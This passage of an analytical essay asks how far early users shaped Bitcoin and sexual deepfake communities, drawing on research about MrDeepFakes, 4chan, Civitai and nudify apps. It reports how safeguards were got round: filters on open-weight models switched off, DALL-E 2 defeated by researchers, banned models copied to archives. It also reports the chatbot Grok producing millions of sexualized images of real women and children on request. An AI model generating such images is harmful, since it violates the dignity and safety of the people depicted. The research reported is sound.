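Nakamoto's design paper proposed payments that need no trusted financial institution, and many early enthusiasts hoped for money beyond the reach of banks and governments. These aims have been only partly met. Makarov and Schoar found that by the end of 2020, exchanges and other intermediaries held 5.5 million bitcoins for customers, roughly a third of those in circulation. About 50 miners controlled close to half of all mining capacity. In March 2025 the US government ordered the creation of a bitcoin reserve, stocked with coins forfeited by criminals.

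Control of Bitcoin was narrow from the start, so its later history is not a fall from an early ideal. Blackburn and colleagues calculate that mining before 2011 was about as concentrated as if five equal miners had run the network. The software could spread control only if many people chose to take part on similar terms. Most later users seem to have wanted an investment, and many found it easier to let a company look after it.

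Bitcoin's record on privacy is similarly mixed. Cypherpunks wanted to shield individuals from surveillance, but its public ledger gave tracing companies a permanent record to search. Makarov and Schoar point out that if regulators made every payment depend on such a company's approval, the company would become the kind of trusted party Bitcoin was supposed to remove. States under sanctions also use cryptocurrency to escape the control of other states, a use that differs from the cypherpunks' original aim.

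Even Nakamoto had little power over who used the currency. In December 2010 Nakamoto publicly asked WikiLeaks, a group that publishes leaked documents, not to take donations in bitcoin, because the attention could destroy such a young project. WikiLeaks began accepting them six months later.

The first users' ideals haven't disappeared. Individuals held 8.5 million bitcoins outside intermediaries at the end of 2020, although that total includes coins whose owners have lost the keys. Far more people probably control their own bitcoin today than in 2010, even if they are a smaller share of all owners.

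### Rules in the software

The rules in Bitcoin's code lasted much better. The best known limits the supply to 21 million bitcoins. Miners received 50 new bitcoins per block at first, and this reward halves every 210,000 blocks, or about every four years. The total can therefore never exceed

210,000 × 50 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 210,000 × 100 = 21,000,000

Anyone can edit their own copy of the software to allow more coins than the cap, but other people's copies will reject the extra coins. This makes the cap a convention with strong increasing returns, since a version of Bitcoin is worth little to someone who uses it alone. Owners also have an interest in keeping the cap, because extra coins would dilute the value of theirs. Later users may defend it as firmly as the founders did without sharing their politics.

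Self-interest explains less about the limit on block size. Nakamoto added the one-megabyte limit in 2010, apparently to stop anyone from flooding the network with junk, and described how a later version could raise it. Few people minded while traffic was light, but as it grew, blocks filled up and fees rose. Böhme, Christin and colleagues (2015), in *Bitcoin*, put the total number of transactions at about 62.5 million by early 2015, and Foley and colleagues count nearly 220 million by April 2017.

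One side wanted larger blocks so that bitcoin could work as everyday cash. The other feared that larger blocks would make it too expensive for ordinary people to keep and check a full copy of the record, leaving that job to companies. Both sides could appeal to the founding ideals. In 2015 Gavin Andresen, who had succeeded Nakamoto as lead developer, and Mike Hearn, another early contributor, released software that allowed eight-megabyte blocks, but too few people adopted it. In May 2017 a group of companies, together with miners who controlled most of the computing power, agreed to double the limit. The organizers gave up that November, after strong opposition from users and developers. By then Bitcoin had adopted a change that fitted more payments into each block by counting part of their data differently, without removing the old limit.

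So the rule outlasted both the founder's apparent willingness to change it and a campaign against it by some of the most prominent early developers. It would stay in place unless nearly everyone agreed to replace it. This looks more like imprinting than the first users getting what they wanted.

In August 2017 some supporters of larger blocks started a separate currency, Bitcoin Cash. It has the same founders, payment history up to that date and 21 million cap as Bitcoin, but its blocks could hold eight megabytes. It is worth a small fraction as much as Bitcoin, which suggests that sharing founders isn't enough to give two currencies the same future. This doesn't prove that small blocks were better, because Bitcoin also kept the name and most of the users.

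### What an early observer could have predicted

Criminals and gamblers did not become cryptocurrency's main users, at least if trading counts as a use, so Silk Road and Satoshi Dice would have been a poor basis for a forecast in 2012. They would have been a better warning about the amount of crime, which grew enormously. But much of that growth came from sanctioned states and companies, which had little in common with the people buying drugs on Silk Road. Darknet markets took in about $2 billion in 2024, around 5 percent of Chainalysis' first estimate of illicit payments for that year.

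The share can therefore fall while the harm grows, as happened in 2016 and again in 2025. The share can still help a legislator decide whether a ban would affect mostly criminals or mostly other people. Early users are a poor guide to both the share and the amount, because these depend on how many people arrive later and what they want.

The FBI closed the online drug market Silk Road in October 2013, and many similar markets opened over the next two years. Demand for drugs and the design of bitcoin were unaffected by the closure, so they may explain both Silk Road and the markets that followed. However, Silk Road had already shown how to combine Tor, bitcoin and seller reviews, and its customers were still there, so its founders may have had a lasting influence on how the trade worked.

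The use of bitcoin for ransom payments follows more plainly from its design. Ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock or steal a victim's files and demand money, are older than Bitcoin. In 1989 a program on floppy disks hid people's files and displayed instructions to mail payment to a post office box in Panama. Attackers need a payment that can cross borders quickly, that nobody can reverse and that doesn't require their name, and bitcoin offered all three to anyone. Michael Brown's early demand shows that one of the first miners saw this possibility, but later gangs would very likely have seen it without him. *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* puts ransom payments at $1.25 billion in 2023 and $814 million in 2024.

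Bitcoin's first users may have had more influence over which currency ransomware gangs demand. Ransom payments and darknet sales are still mostly in bitcoin, while most other illicit payments have moved to stablecoins. This is partly because the companies that issue stablecoins can freeze them. But attackers also need a currency that victims can buy within days, and bitcoin's early lead made it the obvious choice.

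## Sexual deepfake communities from 2017 to 2026

Similar markets operated for two years after Silk Road closed, and the Reddit forum that made sexual deepfakes popular had a successor within eight days of its own closure. Researchers call these deepfakes nonconsensual intimate imagery, a term for sexual images of a real person made or shared without that person's consent, in this case with AI. The first people to make them gathered in one place, and sites and lawmakers have since tried several times to stop the practice. This makes it a good case for asking whether the community kept the practice going or was only the first to take it up.

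### From Reddit to MrDeepFakes

The Reddit forum r/deepfakes had over 90,000 subscribers, according to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026). Reddit banned it in February 2018, about two months after it became widely known. MrDeepFakes, an independent site for sexual deepfakes of celebrities, opened the following week with a discussion forum. *Studying the Online Deepfake Community* (Timmerman, Mehta and colleagues, 2023) compared what people discussed on the two forums, using surviving Reddit posts and MrDeepFakes posts up to August 2021.

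| Topic | Share of threads on r/deepfakes | Share of threads on MrDeepFakes |
|---|---|---|
| Technical help | 49% | 42% |
| Requests for particular fakes | 18% | 14% |
| General discussion, including ethics and law | 11% | 4% |
| Finished fakes | 4% | 15% |
| Material for making fakes | 3% | 21% |

Technical help was the largest topic on both Reddit and MrDeepFakes, but members of MrDeepFakes, the newer forum, exchanged far more finished work and raw material. They also argued less, with general discussion drawing 4 percent of comments, compared with 20 percent on Reddit. Reddit threads about ethics had averaged 31 comments, compared with 8 for technical threads. People with doubts may not have followed the others to a site devoted to sexual deepfakes.

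Timmerman and colleagues found that a vocal group on MrDeepFakes still thought it wrong to make sexual deepfakes without consent. Others replied that a video isn't violence, that this was a new art form, or that people had been pasting faces onto bodies for decades. Members who discussed fraud all opposed it, partly because they expected it to bring stricter laws.

The ban seems to have greatly shrunk the community. From January 2020 to August 2021, the MrDeepFakes forum averaged about 725 posts a month, roughly 9.5 percent of the Reddit forum's peak in January 2018. However, press coverage had inflated that peak (one member credited it with bringing in 100,000 people), and some who joined out of curiosity would have left even without a ban.

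MrDeepFakes then grew quickly. Han, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace*, counted about 43,000 videos there in November 2023, with over 1.5 billion views. Public requests for videos had more than tripled since 2021. Most viewers probably arrived long after the Reddit forum had gone, so the practice lasted even as its users changed. But Google searches for deepfakes began rising at about the same time as activity on the site, so many newcomers may have wanted such videos before they found it.

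### Which rules the members enforced

MrDeepFakes had written rules and moderators who could enforce them, a combination that helped early rules last on Wikipedia. The rules allowed only celebrities as targets, required them to have minimum numbers of social media followers, and banned scenes of rape, abuse or humiliation. Han and colleagues looked up the 1,942 people who appeared most often. They found no account close to these minimums for 271 of them, and no online presence at all for 29. Searches for terms related to violence and abuse returned 1,017 videos.

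Moderators also left up requests that openly broke the rules. In eight of 263 sampled paid requests, the buyer said the target wasn't a celebrity. One of these buyers described the target as a partner and later thanked the seller for the result.

The site was much stricter about workmanship. To get a "verified" badge, makers had to show that their work was their own, have at least three videos on the site and have no moderator warnings. About 1,880 people had uploaded videos, but only 488 held the badge. One moderator warned buyers against cheap offers and complained that one seller's work was bad enough to deserve a ban.

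So moderators aren't enough to preserve a rule if they have little reason to enforce it. Buyers, sellers and moderators all benefited from better videos, but most of the people who would have benefited from the other rules were not members.

Besides sex and money, approval from other members gave people a reason to take part. About 7 percent of the sampled requests presented the video as a contribution to the community, and ten described it as art. Someone who only wanted a video for private use would have had no need to say this, though flattering a seller might have helped them bargain.

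### How newcomers learn

A community can pass on a practice by making it easier to learn and by rewarding people who learn it. Newcomers often visited MrDeepFakes for help, because making a convincing fake was difficult and few mainstream sites offered any. Timmerman and colleagues sampled 30 YouTube tutorials on deepfakes and found that 17 linked to the home pages of face-swapping programs, which in turn directed users to MrDeepFakes for assistance. Someone with a general interest in face-swapping could therefore end up asking questions on a site for sexual deepfakes.

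In *It Takes a Forum*, Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues (2026) studied how such learning works on larger sites. They collected 282,154 posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with little moderation, and 78,308 posts and comments from six sections of Reddit, all from June to November 2025. They labeled the 4chan posts by purpose, such as asking for an image, sharing one or explaining how to make one. They labeled 400 by hand and used software for the rest.

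Most people who asked for an image on 4chan didn't get one. The software found 17,702 such requests and only 62 that someone fulfilled, though it tended to miss things, so the true number fulfilled is probably higher. Questions about how to make images did better, and posts that shared the means to make them received more replies than any other kind. Members also posted the same guides at the start of each new discussion.

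These guides resemble the introductory texts that Usenet veterans posted every month, but they taught something newcomers needed to get what they came for, which makes a practice easier to pass on. Usenet newcomers could post without learning any manners, while people on 4chan who wanted an image and couldn't get anyone to make it had to learn the skill or pay for an app.

Among 71 users in the study who moved from talking or asking to making images, 40 (56.3 percent) had previously interacted with a member who taught others. Teaching posts made up only 1.3 percent of the total, so Medeiros and colleagues suggest that disrupting the teachers could do more than removing images.

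That would be a strong conclusion to draw from 71 people. Over 95 percent of the posts were anonymous, and the researchers could follow only the 391 users who chose to post under a name, who may be unusually committed members. The 56.3 percent figure also needs to be compared with the rate among users who didn't become makers. Of the 391, 219 never posted an image they had made. If about 123 of those had also interacted with a teacher, the rate would be 56 percent in both groups, and contact with teachers wouldn't help predict who becomes a maker. Even a large difference could arise because people who already intend to make images seek out teachers. But the researchers couldn't see lessons from before June 2025, or any that users received while posting anonymously, so 56.3 percent may understate contact with teachers.

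Sexual deepfake communities clearly teach people how to make deepfakes, and some makers have used that teaching. It is much less certain how many would have learned without it, since they could have used tutorials elsewhere.

Members of the 4chan group admired people who could make images on their own computers and looked down on paying a company to do it. Nearly 90 percent of reactions to shared files for making images of a particular person were positive, while 30 percent of reactions to commercial apps were negative. Members of MrDeepFakes also respected skill, but the two groups may have shared this norm because the work was difficult in both places, rather than because one group influenced the other.

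### Apps and their customers

Medeiros and colleagues found that making sexual deepfakes can spread through referral rewards, with hardly any need for a community. They searched Reddit for mentions of 54 commercial apps that turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, and found 3,683 posts and comments. Two-thirds contained a referral link, which typically earned the poster free credits when someone else signed up or paid.

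The ten most active promoters each posted such links on fewer than 15 days, and posting often didn't get them much attention. In one discussion, people asked each other to click on their links. These users didn't need a reputation or an interest in how the software worked. An app's customers can also get an image without learning what people on 4chan had to learn.

Mentions of the most popular app fell sharply in October 2025, after its owner changed the terms so that it could end rewards and remove credits. Many of the remaining mentions were complaints about lost credits. This suggests that people promoted the app more for payment than out of loyalty, although some users moved to other apps.

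The founders of r/deepfakes may still have influenced these apps indirectly, by showing that there was a market and by improving the software. But the companies have an obvious financial motive, and their customers can learn the practice from an advertisement. If the founders' only influence was to show that demand existed, it would be hard to distinguish from the effect of the demand itself.

### Civitai's changing mix

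Civitai opened in November 2022 as a place to share customized image generators, most of them based on open-weight models. Many of its users make landscapes, cartoon characters or fantasy art. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) examined records of over 40 million images posted there. Sexual or otherwise adult images rose from 41 percent of uploads in January 2023 to 80 percent in December 2024.

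Adult content isn't itself misuse. An explicit picture of an invented adult doesn't depict a real person without their consent, and half of the models on the site were tagged "character" and about a third "anime". The adult category also seems to include everything above the site's mildest rating, which would cover revealing clothing and some violence. The site assigned these ratings partly with software, and such software is more likely to misclassify pictures of women as explicit.

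Even with these limits, the rise counts against the idea that Civitai's first users fixed its culture. In the Pólya urn, where every newcomer copies an existing member, the expected share would have stayed at 41 percent, so something must have pushed it upward. Newcomers may have wanted adult images more than the first users did, or people who disliked such images may have left. The site's design could also have contributed, since adult images attracted more engagement and users could reward creators with a virtual currency.

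Paid requests on Civitai changed in the same direction. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) reports that the adult share of 4,847 requests rose steadily between October 2023 and January 2025. Only 323, about 7 percent, were for images or models of real people. These requests were more concentrated among a few users than the others were, so a community's total output can change for reasons largely unrelated to its worst misuse.

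Downloadable models of real people are a better measure of potential misuse. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found 34,439 models tagged "celebrity" on Civitai, which had been downloaded 14.9 million times. Of 2,083 models of real people examined more closely on Civitai and one other site, 96 percent depicted women. Not every download led to a sexual image, and Civitai's policy prohibited suggestive pictures of real people. But many models had labels that suggested sexual use, and a single downloaded model can produce any number of images.

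Uploads of these models also grew, reaching almost 2,400 in December 2024. They jumped in August of that year, when a new image generator with open weights came out. This suggests that technology was a cause, since an established group's culture wouldn't normally change so much in one month. A small group still uploaded many of the models. Of the 2,804 uploaders, one had uploaded 975 models, while about half had uploaded only one.

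Wagner and Cetinic identify an older influence that did persist, the vocabulary of an anime image board, which has many detailed terms for sex and comparatively few for nature or art history. People who customize a generator need written labels for their training pictures, and they usually let software write them. The researchers could identify the kind of labeling software used for about 11,000 of the site's most downloaded models. Over 70 percent of these models used the board's vocabulary, so even users who had never heard of the board were sorting their pictures into its categories.

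This is a plausible founder effect, because the vocabulary came from one community and spread through tools that later users adopted for convenience. But it doesn't show that different labels would have led people to make different pictures. Users who wanted sexual images could have added their own terms, and they may have chosen this software because it already had sexual terms.

### The closure of MrDeepFakes

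On April 28, 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish nonconsensual intimate imagery, including images made with AI. The president had already indicated he would sign it. A week after the vote, MrDeepFakes shut down, saying a "critical service provider" had permanently ended its service.

If the practice depended on that site, activity should have fallen, or at least not grown elsewhere. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, looked for changes on 4chan and two other sites, which they call A and B to avoid sending them visitors. Because the sites might have been growing anyway, they compared activity with a synthetic control, an estimate of what would have happened without the law and the closure.

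The method starts with other sections of the same site that the events shouldn't have affected, in this case sections for other kinds of pornography. It gives each section a weight and chooses the weights so that the combination tracks the deepfake section as closely as possible before the events. In any later week t, the expected number of posts is

expected(t) = w₁y₁(t) + w₂y₂(t) + … + wₖyₖ(t)

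where y₁ to yₖ are the numbers of posts in the comparison sections and the weights w₁ to wₖ are never negative and add up to 1. Suppose the best match is 60 percent of one section and 40 percent of another. If those sections have 1,000 and 500 posts in a later week, the expected number is 800. An actual count of 1,100 would be 300 above it.

The researchers then repeated the calculation for each comparison section, as if the events had targeted that section. Chance is a less likely explanation if the deepfake section departs from its expected trend more than the others do, relative to how well the method fitted each section before the events. The table shows the results for the 23 weeks after the House vote.

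| Section and measure | Average weekly difference from expectation | Rank among the sections compared |
|---|---|---|
| Site A, deepfakes: posts | +737 | 1 of 27 |
| Site A, deepfakes: newly active contributors | +111 | 1 of 27 |
| Site B, AI-generated: posts | +103 | 1 of 51 |
| Site B, AI-generated: newly active contributors | +11 | 1 of 56 |
| Site B, fakes: posts | +17 | 23 of 43 |
| Site B, celebrities: posts | −65 | 8 of 48 |
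| 4chan, requests: posts | +3,294 | 1 of 10 |

Activity was at or above the expected level almost everywhere, and the one decline was small enough to be due to chance. The increase on Site A was large, given that its deepfake section averaged roughly 1,500 posts a week over the study. The closure and the law didn't stop people from sharing these images.

The evidence that the events caused an increase is weaker. On Site A, posts began to exceed the expected trend in mid-March, more than a month before the House vote and around the time of a compliance deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act. Users may also have anticipated the US law. On Site B, the section that grew was for AI-generated images in general, which can show invented people, while the section for fakes of real people stayed close to its expected trend.

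4chan was offline from April 14 to April 25, which makes its trend around the House vote hard to interpret. There were also so few sections to compare that even a first-place rank would occur by chance one time in ten. In a sample of 1,000 posts that opened discussions in the section, 86 percent asked for AI-made sexual images of real people.

Better or cheaper software could also explain all of the increases. It would lead people to post more AI-made images without affecting the sections for ordinary pornography, so comparing against those sections can't show what would have happened without the law and the closure. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro acknowledge that other influences may remain.

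### Two events in one week

The effects of the law and the closure can't be separated because the two events came within eight days of each other and affected the same sections. The law may have discouraged some people from posting while the closure sent others to new sites, and the data show only the net change. For example, posts on Site A would rise by 737 a week if the law reduced them by 300 and displaced MrDeepFakes users added 1,037, or if the law had no effect and displaced users added 737.

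More weeks of data wouldn't separate the effects of the law from those of the closure. Researchers would need a place where one happened without the other, but MrDeepFakes closed for users in every country at once. The law may also have caused the closure, if the service provider withdrew because of it. In that case, the law acted both directly and by closing the site. Civitai also banned models of real people in the same month, which makes the effects even harder to separate.

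The law's own effect is also uncertain because platforms didn't have to remove images at a victim's request until May 2026, long after the study's last week. Medeiros and colleagues found that 4chan users knew about the Act, but many dismissed it because they saw no arrests. A few moved their more extreme images to private groups, believing that the law didn't apply there. Counts of public posts wouldn't include that activity.

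### A surviving culture or a standing demand

The community's culture may have survived the closure of its largest forum in May 2025. By then, people had been exchanging guides and software for over seven years, so the closure couldn't erase what they had learned. The community's quick move from Reddit in 2018 supports this reading, as does the similar mix of topics on the new site.

The other reading is that demand never depended on MrDeepFakes. Site A began growing before MrDeepFakes closed, the apps recruited customers by paying for referrals, and models of real people multiplied after better software appeared. Ding and colleagues compare the Reddit forum of December 2017 with an incident in December 2025, when X users had the chatbot Grok make thousands of sexualized images of women and girls. The software, the company and the scale had all changed, but women were still the main targets.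 People with no connection to the first forum could have targeted women for the same reasons its members did.

Knowing who took part after the closure would help decide between the two readings, but Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro can't tell how many of the new contributors on other sites had ties to MrDeepFakes. They counted contributors as "newly active" if they hadn't posted on that site for two months, so the group could include regulars returning after a break.

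r/deepfakes and MrDeepFakes concentrated on celebrities. So did the part of 4chan where people exchanged guides. Software labeled 6,098 posts there as requests for celebrities and only 190 as requests for people the poster knew. But in the part of 4chan where people mainly asked others to make images, most targets seemed to be private individuals, whom posters often described as girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates. The older focus on celebrities has lasted mainly among people who teach one another, which is consistent with the early culture surviving there. Makers may also choose celebrities because plenty of pictures of them are available.

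Demand probably explains more of the total volume than the early community does, because much of the growth came from people who had little need of that community. Its influence is easier to see among skilled makers, who still depend on guides and each other's help. For them, Reddit's 2018 ban is the more informative test, because few alternatives existed then. Activity on the successor site stayed far below Reddit's peak for more than three years, so the ban may have delayed the practice's growth without preventing it.

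## Comparing image and video models released in different ways

People wanted sexual deepfakes before software could make them, so demand alone can't explain why people misuse some image generators far more than others. If two generators come out at about the same time, with similar abilities and the same public demand, a large difference in misuse probably comes from how their companies designed and released them.

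The two products may also have attracted different first users, so it helps to look at successive models with largely the same users, and at a product used mostly by the general public.

### DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion

OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in April 2022, and Stability AI released Stable Diffusion that August. Both could turn a short written description into a fairly realistic picture. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares what happened after each release.

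OpenAI filtered sexual images out of DALL-E 2's training data, blocked explicit requests and celebrity names, checked the finished pictures and suspended suspicious accounts. People could use the model only through OpenAI's servers, and at first they had to join a waitlist. Researchers later got some sexual images past these safeguards, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 on a large scale to make sexual images of particular people.

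Stability AI published Stable Diffusion's weights with a license and a filter for sexual images, but people who downloaded the model could switch the filter off. The training pictures came from a loosely filtered collection of web images that contained pornography and, as a researcher reported in 2023, child sexual abuse material. Within weeks of the release, other developers released software that could teach such a model what a particular person looked like from a few photographs. Modified versions of Stable Diffusion became the main tools for making nonconsensual intimate imagery.

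The two models differed in their training data, filters, first users and who held the weights, so this comparison can't show which difference mattered most. Misuse of DALL-E 2 would be harder for outsiders to see, because OpenAI kept the records, while modified versions of Stable Diffusion are posted on public websites with labels describing what they do. Still, a large community that misused DALL-E 2 would probably have left traces on forums, as Stable Diffusion's did.

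### Three generations of Stable Diffusion

Stability AI's later releases make a better comparison, because the company changed the training data but kept publishing the weights. In November 2022 it released Stable Diffusion 2.0, trained on images filtered to remove adult content. It appears to have resumed training on adult images for SDXL, released in July 2023. Kamachee and colleagues infer this from how people used SDXL, since its technical report gives no details. They searched Civitai, a site for sharing customized generators, for adult material connected with each generation of the model.

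| Generation | Customized models tagged as adult | Adult models per 100 other models | Search results for adult images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | 37,075 | 49 | at least 179,345 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | 186 | 20 | 128 |
| SDXL | 19,015 | 69 | at least 300,000 |

Version 1.x has about 200 times as many adult models as 2.x. But the ratios in the table imply that it also has about 80 times as many other models, roughly 76,000 compared with 930. Most of the difference therefore arose because people avoided 2.x for every purpose. The adult share of all customized models also fell, from about a third to a sixth.

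Filtering may have been one reason they avoided version 2.0. One Reddit user wrote that it was "abandoned because it can not generate any NSFW content" ("not safe for work", usually meaning adult material). Others complained that it was bad at depicting celebrities and imitating artists. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that changes to the model's architecture could also have contributed.

Users could easily reject 2.0 because they already had the first generation's weights. If the filtered model had come first, more of them might have trained it to make adult images, so the figure of 186 probably overstates what filtering would achieve when no unfiltered model is available.

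The first generation's users may also have influenced later users by changing what the company did. If Stability AI brought back adult images because those first users had rejected 2.0, that would be a founder effect. But it may not have brought them back, it hasn't given a reason if it did, and different first users might have made the same complaints.

### Video models

Realistic AI video became widely available about three years after realistic AI images. In October 2025 Kamachee and colleagues identified ten popular families of open-weight video models. They then counted search results for each family on six Reddit forums, Civitai and an archive of Civitai's models. The table shows each family's share of the adult results, then its share of the other results.

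| Model family | Reddit posts (adult / other) | Customized models on Civitai and the archive (adult / other) | Videos on Civitai (adult / other) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x, from Alibaba | 40% / 16% | 62% / 41% | 94% / 91% |
| Stable Video Diffusion, from Stability AI | 46% / 24% | 8% / 9% | not available |
| HunyuanVideo, from Tencent | 6% / 9% | 16% / 24% | 5% / 3% |
| The other seven | 8% / 52% | 14% / 26% | 1% / 6% |

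A few model families account for most of the adult results. Wan's share of adult videos on Civitai, 94 percent, is barely higher than its 91 percent share of other videos there, so its lead on that site mostly reflects its general popularity. The shares also cover only these ten families, so they don't measure what fraction of all adult AI video comes from models with open weights.

Kamachee and colleagues used search results for adult content as a proxy for nonconsensual imagery, partly because searching for such imagery directly would raise legal and ethical problems. The proxy works only if people use the same models for adult content in general and for sexual videos of real people. Much adult content shows invented people or cartoon characters, although the researchers saw no sign that any of these video models was used disproportionately for cartoons. Some search terms, such as "Cosmos"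 and "mochi", are also ordinary words, and a result may be a complaint about a model rather than an example of its use.

For video, evidence from actual nonconsensual imagery supports using search counts as a proxy. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) collected 8,203 videos from 4chan's request board between late January and early March 2026. Over 98 percent of a sample were AI-generated sexual content. A commercial detector attributed 66.5 percent of the videos to Wan and 7.3 percent to HunyuanVideo. It attributed 42.4 percent of the fully AI-generated images to Stable Diffusion and SDXL, more than three years after Stable Diffusion was first released. The detector can make mistakes, but these results agree reasonably well with the search counts.

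It is much less clear why Wan leads. Alibaba reported in one sentence that it filtered inappropriate content out of Wan's training data, but didn't say how strict the filter was. The developer of another family, Mochi 1, reported no safeguards, yet Mochi accounted for only 0.7 percent of the adult models on Civitai and the archive, compared with 13.6 percent of the other models there. Users may prefer whichever model makes the best videos, and some developers may have used safeguards they didn't describe. Kamachee and colleagues wrote to all ten developers and received one brief reply. Their video counts show that adult use is concentrated in a few models, but the evidence that developers' safeguards explain this pattern comes mainly from the history of Stable Diffusion.

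### Grok on X

Grok provides a test with a very different group of users. Its developer, xAI, owns the social network X, where users can reply to a photograph and ask Grok to alter it. Grok then posts the result in the same thread. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, point out that people previously had to find a tool, give it pictures of the target, generate an image in private and post it somewhere else. Grok combined these steps into one public request.

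The surge began after xAI introduced image editing in December 2025. In a New York Times analysis, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images on X in the nine days from December 31 to January 8, about fourteen times the 311,762 it posted in the previous nine days. They estimated that at least 41 percent of the 4.4 million, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women.

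The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, reached a higher figure by including men and children. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that the group classed 65 percent of a random sample of 20,000 images as sexualized, which implies about 3 million of the 4.6 million images Grok generated in 11 days. The sample included 101 sexualized images of children, or about 23,000 when scaled up.

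Neither estimate is a count of nonconsensual images. The Center's definition included people in swimwear, and SpaceDaily notes that the Center didn't report how many images lacked the consent of the people shown. Even so, the scale far exceeded that of the specialist forums. Conger and colleagues compare it with the 43,000 videos on MrDeepFakes in 2023, although each of those videos took much more work to make.

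Specialists already knew about Grok. It accounted for 12.9 percent of the model mentions in the 4chan group that Medeiros and colleagues studied in the second half of 2025, slightly more than Stable Diffusion. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports that Telegram users also exchanged tips. But someone on X could see what others had asked Grok for and make the same request in a few words, without joining a forum or following a guide.

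Elon Musk, the most prominent early user, may have mattered more than the specialists. On December 31, Musk, who controls xAI, shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini, and Conger and colleagues report that interest in the feature surged that day. His post could have both advertised the feature and made this use of it seem acceptable. Because image editing was so new, we can't tell from the timing how much of the surge would have happened without him.

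On January 8, the company limited Grok's image generation on X to paying users, which significantly reduced the number of images. About a week later, it said nobody could use Grok's X account to put real people in revealing clothing. Grok then stopped responding to most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The new limits didn't apply to Grok's separate app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private.

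The European Commission and authorities in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations. In September, Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to put measures in place against illegal intimate images and deepfakes. It was still issuing updates on its Grok investigation in October (Ofcom, 2026).

Fontana and colleagues measured how much abuse remained on X after the restrictions. Between February 19 and March 27, 2026, they collected about 2 million public conversations with Grok, including 50,041 with images they could analyze. An AI model flagged possible abuse, and a person checked every flagged case. In 1,526 of the conversations with these images, or 3.05 percent, a user had explicitly asked for an intimate image of a real person and Grok had supplied it. The share falls to 2.94 percent without the 57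 requests in which users presented themselves as the person pictured.

The 41 percent and 3 percent figures aren't comparable, because the first covers all sexualized images of women and the second covers only explicit requests about real people that Grok fulfilled. Fontana and colleagues have no data from before the restrictions and didn't estimate Grok's total output. The drop in January is fairly clear, but there are no comparable figures for how much lower the volume was by March. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that such material was still available.

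The misuse that remained came disproportionately from repeat users. Of the 839 people behind the 1,526 cases, 170 had made more than one successful request. They accounted for 56.2 percent of the cases, and nine of them accounted for 20.3 percent. Repeat use was probably more common than these figures suggest, since the researchers saw only a sample of each person's requests.

The Grok episode supports the view that company choices matter, but it also shows that keeping the weights private isn't enough to prevent misuse. DALL-E 2 and Grok both ran on company servers, but only Grok produced millions of sexualized images. Because xAI held the weights, it was able to cut the volume within days, which Stability AI could not do once people had downloaded Stable Diffusion.

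### Civitai's ban on models of real people

Websites that distribute open-weight models can also set rules. Civitai tightened its content rules on April 23, 2025, and in May it banned models designed to recreate real people. Kamachee and colleagues attribute the ban to new regulations and pressure from payment processors, one of which stopped serving the site. Payment companies can influence such a site because it needs them to collect money from its users.

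After Civitai changed its rules on April 23, 2025, users responded by copying models to an archive site. Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, searched eight model-sharing sites for image models advertised for purposes that such sites prohibit or restrict. Nearly half of the models they dated to April 2025 appeared on that archive site on April 24. The number of new models of this kind on Civitai barely fell, from 451 in April to 446 in May.

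That small decline is weak evidence of whether the ban on real people worked. Only 935 of the 23,947 models that Wang and colleagues found, about 4 percent, depicted real people. If the same was true of the 451 new models in April, around 18 depicted real people, and even a completely effective ban would have reduced the total only to about 433. The researchers also updated their data through May 2026, so they may have missed models that Civitai had deleted by then. Hawkins and colleagues had counted far more new celebrity models in a single month.

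Other evidence suggests that the ban made models of real people harder to find but did not eliminate them. Users saved more than 5,000 of these models and uploaded them to Hugging Face, where some stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them. That is about a seventh of the number of celebrity models Hawkins and colleagues counted, though other copies surely exist elsewhere. In July 2025 a 4chan user complained that people now had to make private replacements, and that models of two celebrities could not be found anywhere.

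Medeiros and colleagues found that mentions of tools and guides on 4chan rose briefly in July and August 2025, which may mean that people displaced from Civitai were looking for alternatives. However, their data begin in June, after the ban, so they don't show how common these mentions were before it.

Cui and colleagues found that people on 4chan shared adult models almost entirely through one archive. Of the models shared this way, 63 percent had disappeared from their original site at least once but were still available. People have most reason to link to an archive when the original has gone, so this figure doesn't show what share of deleted models survive. No study has measured whether Civitai's ban reduced the number of nonconsensual images people made.

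### Whether communities can undo a company's choices

One objection is that communities modify whatever companies release, and they do modify a great deal. Ghosh and colleagues found that most paid requests on Civitai were for small add-on models, which buyers can reuse indefinitely and which steer a generator toward things its developer may not have intended. Among the 22,135 models in Wang and colleagues' collection that name the model they were built on, 57 percent use Illustrious or Pony, both of which other developers made by modifying SDXL.

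But those communities started from a model that a company had chosen to publish, and they mostly passed over the one that would have needed the most work. A further 22 percent of the models in the collection use the first two generations of Stable Diffusion, and Civitai's figures suggest that very few of those use the second. Nearly every model can be modified, but the work required seems to affect which ones people choose. Developers may be able to make modification harder. Kamachee and colleagues describe experimental methods that hinder retraining a model for sexual content, although most current methods are still fairly easy to defeat.

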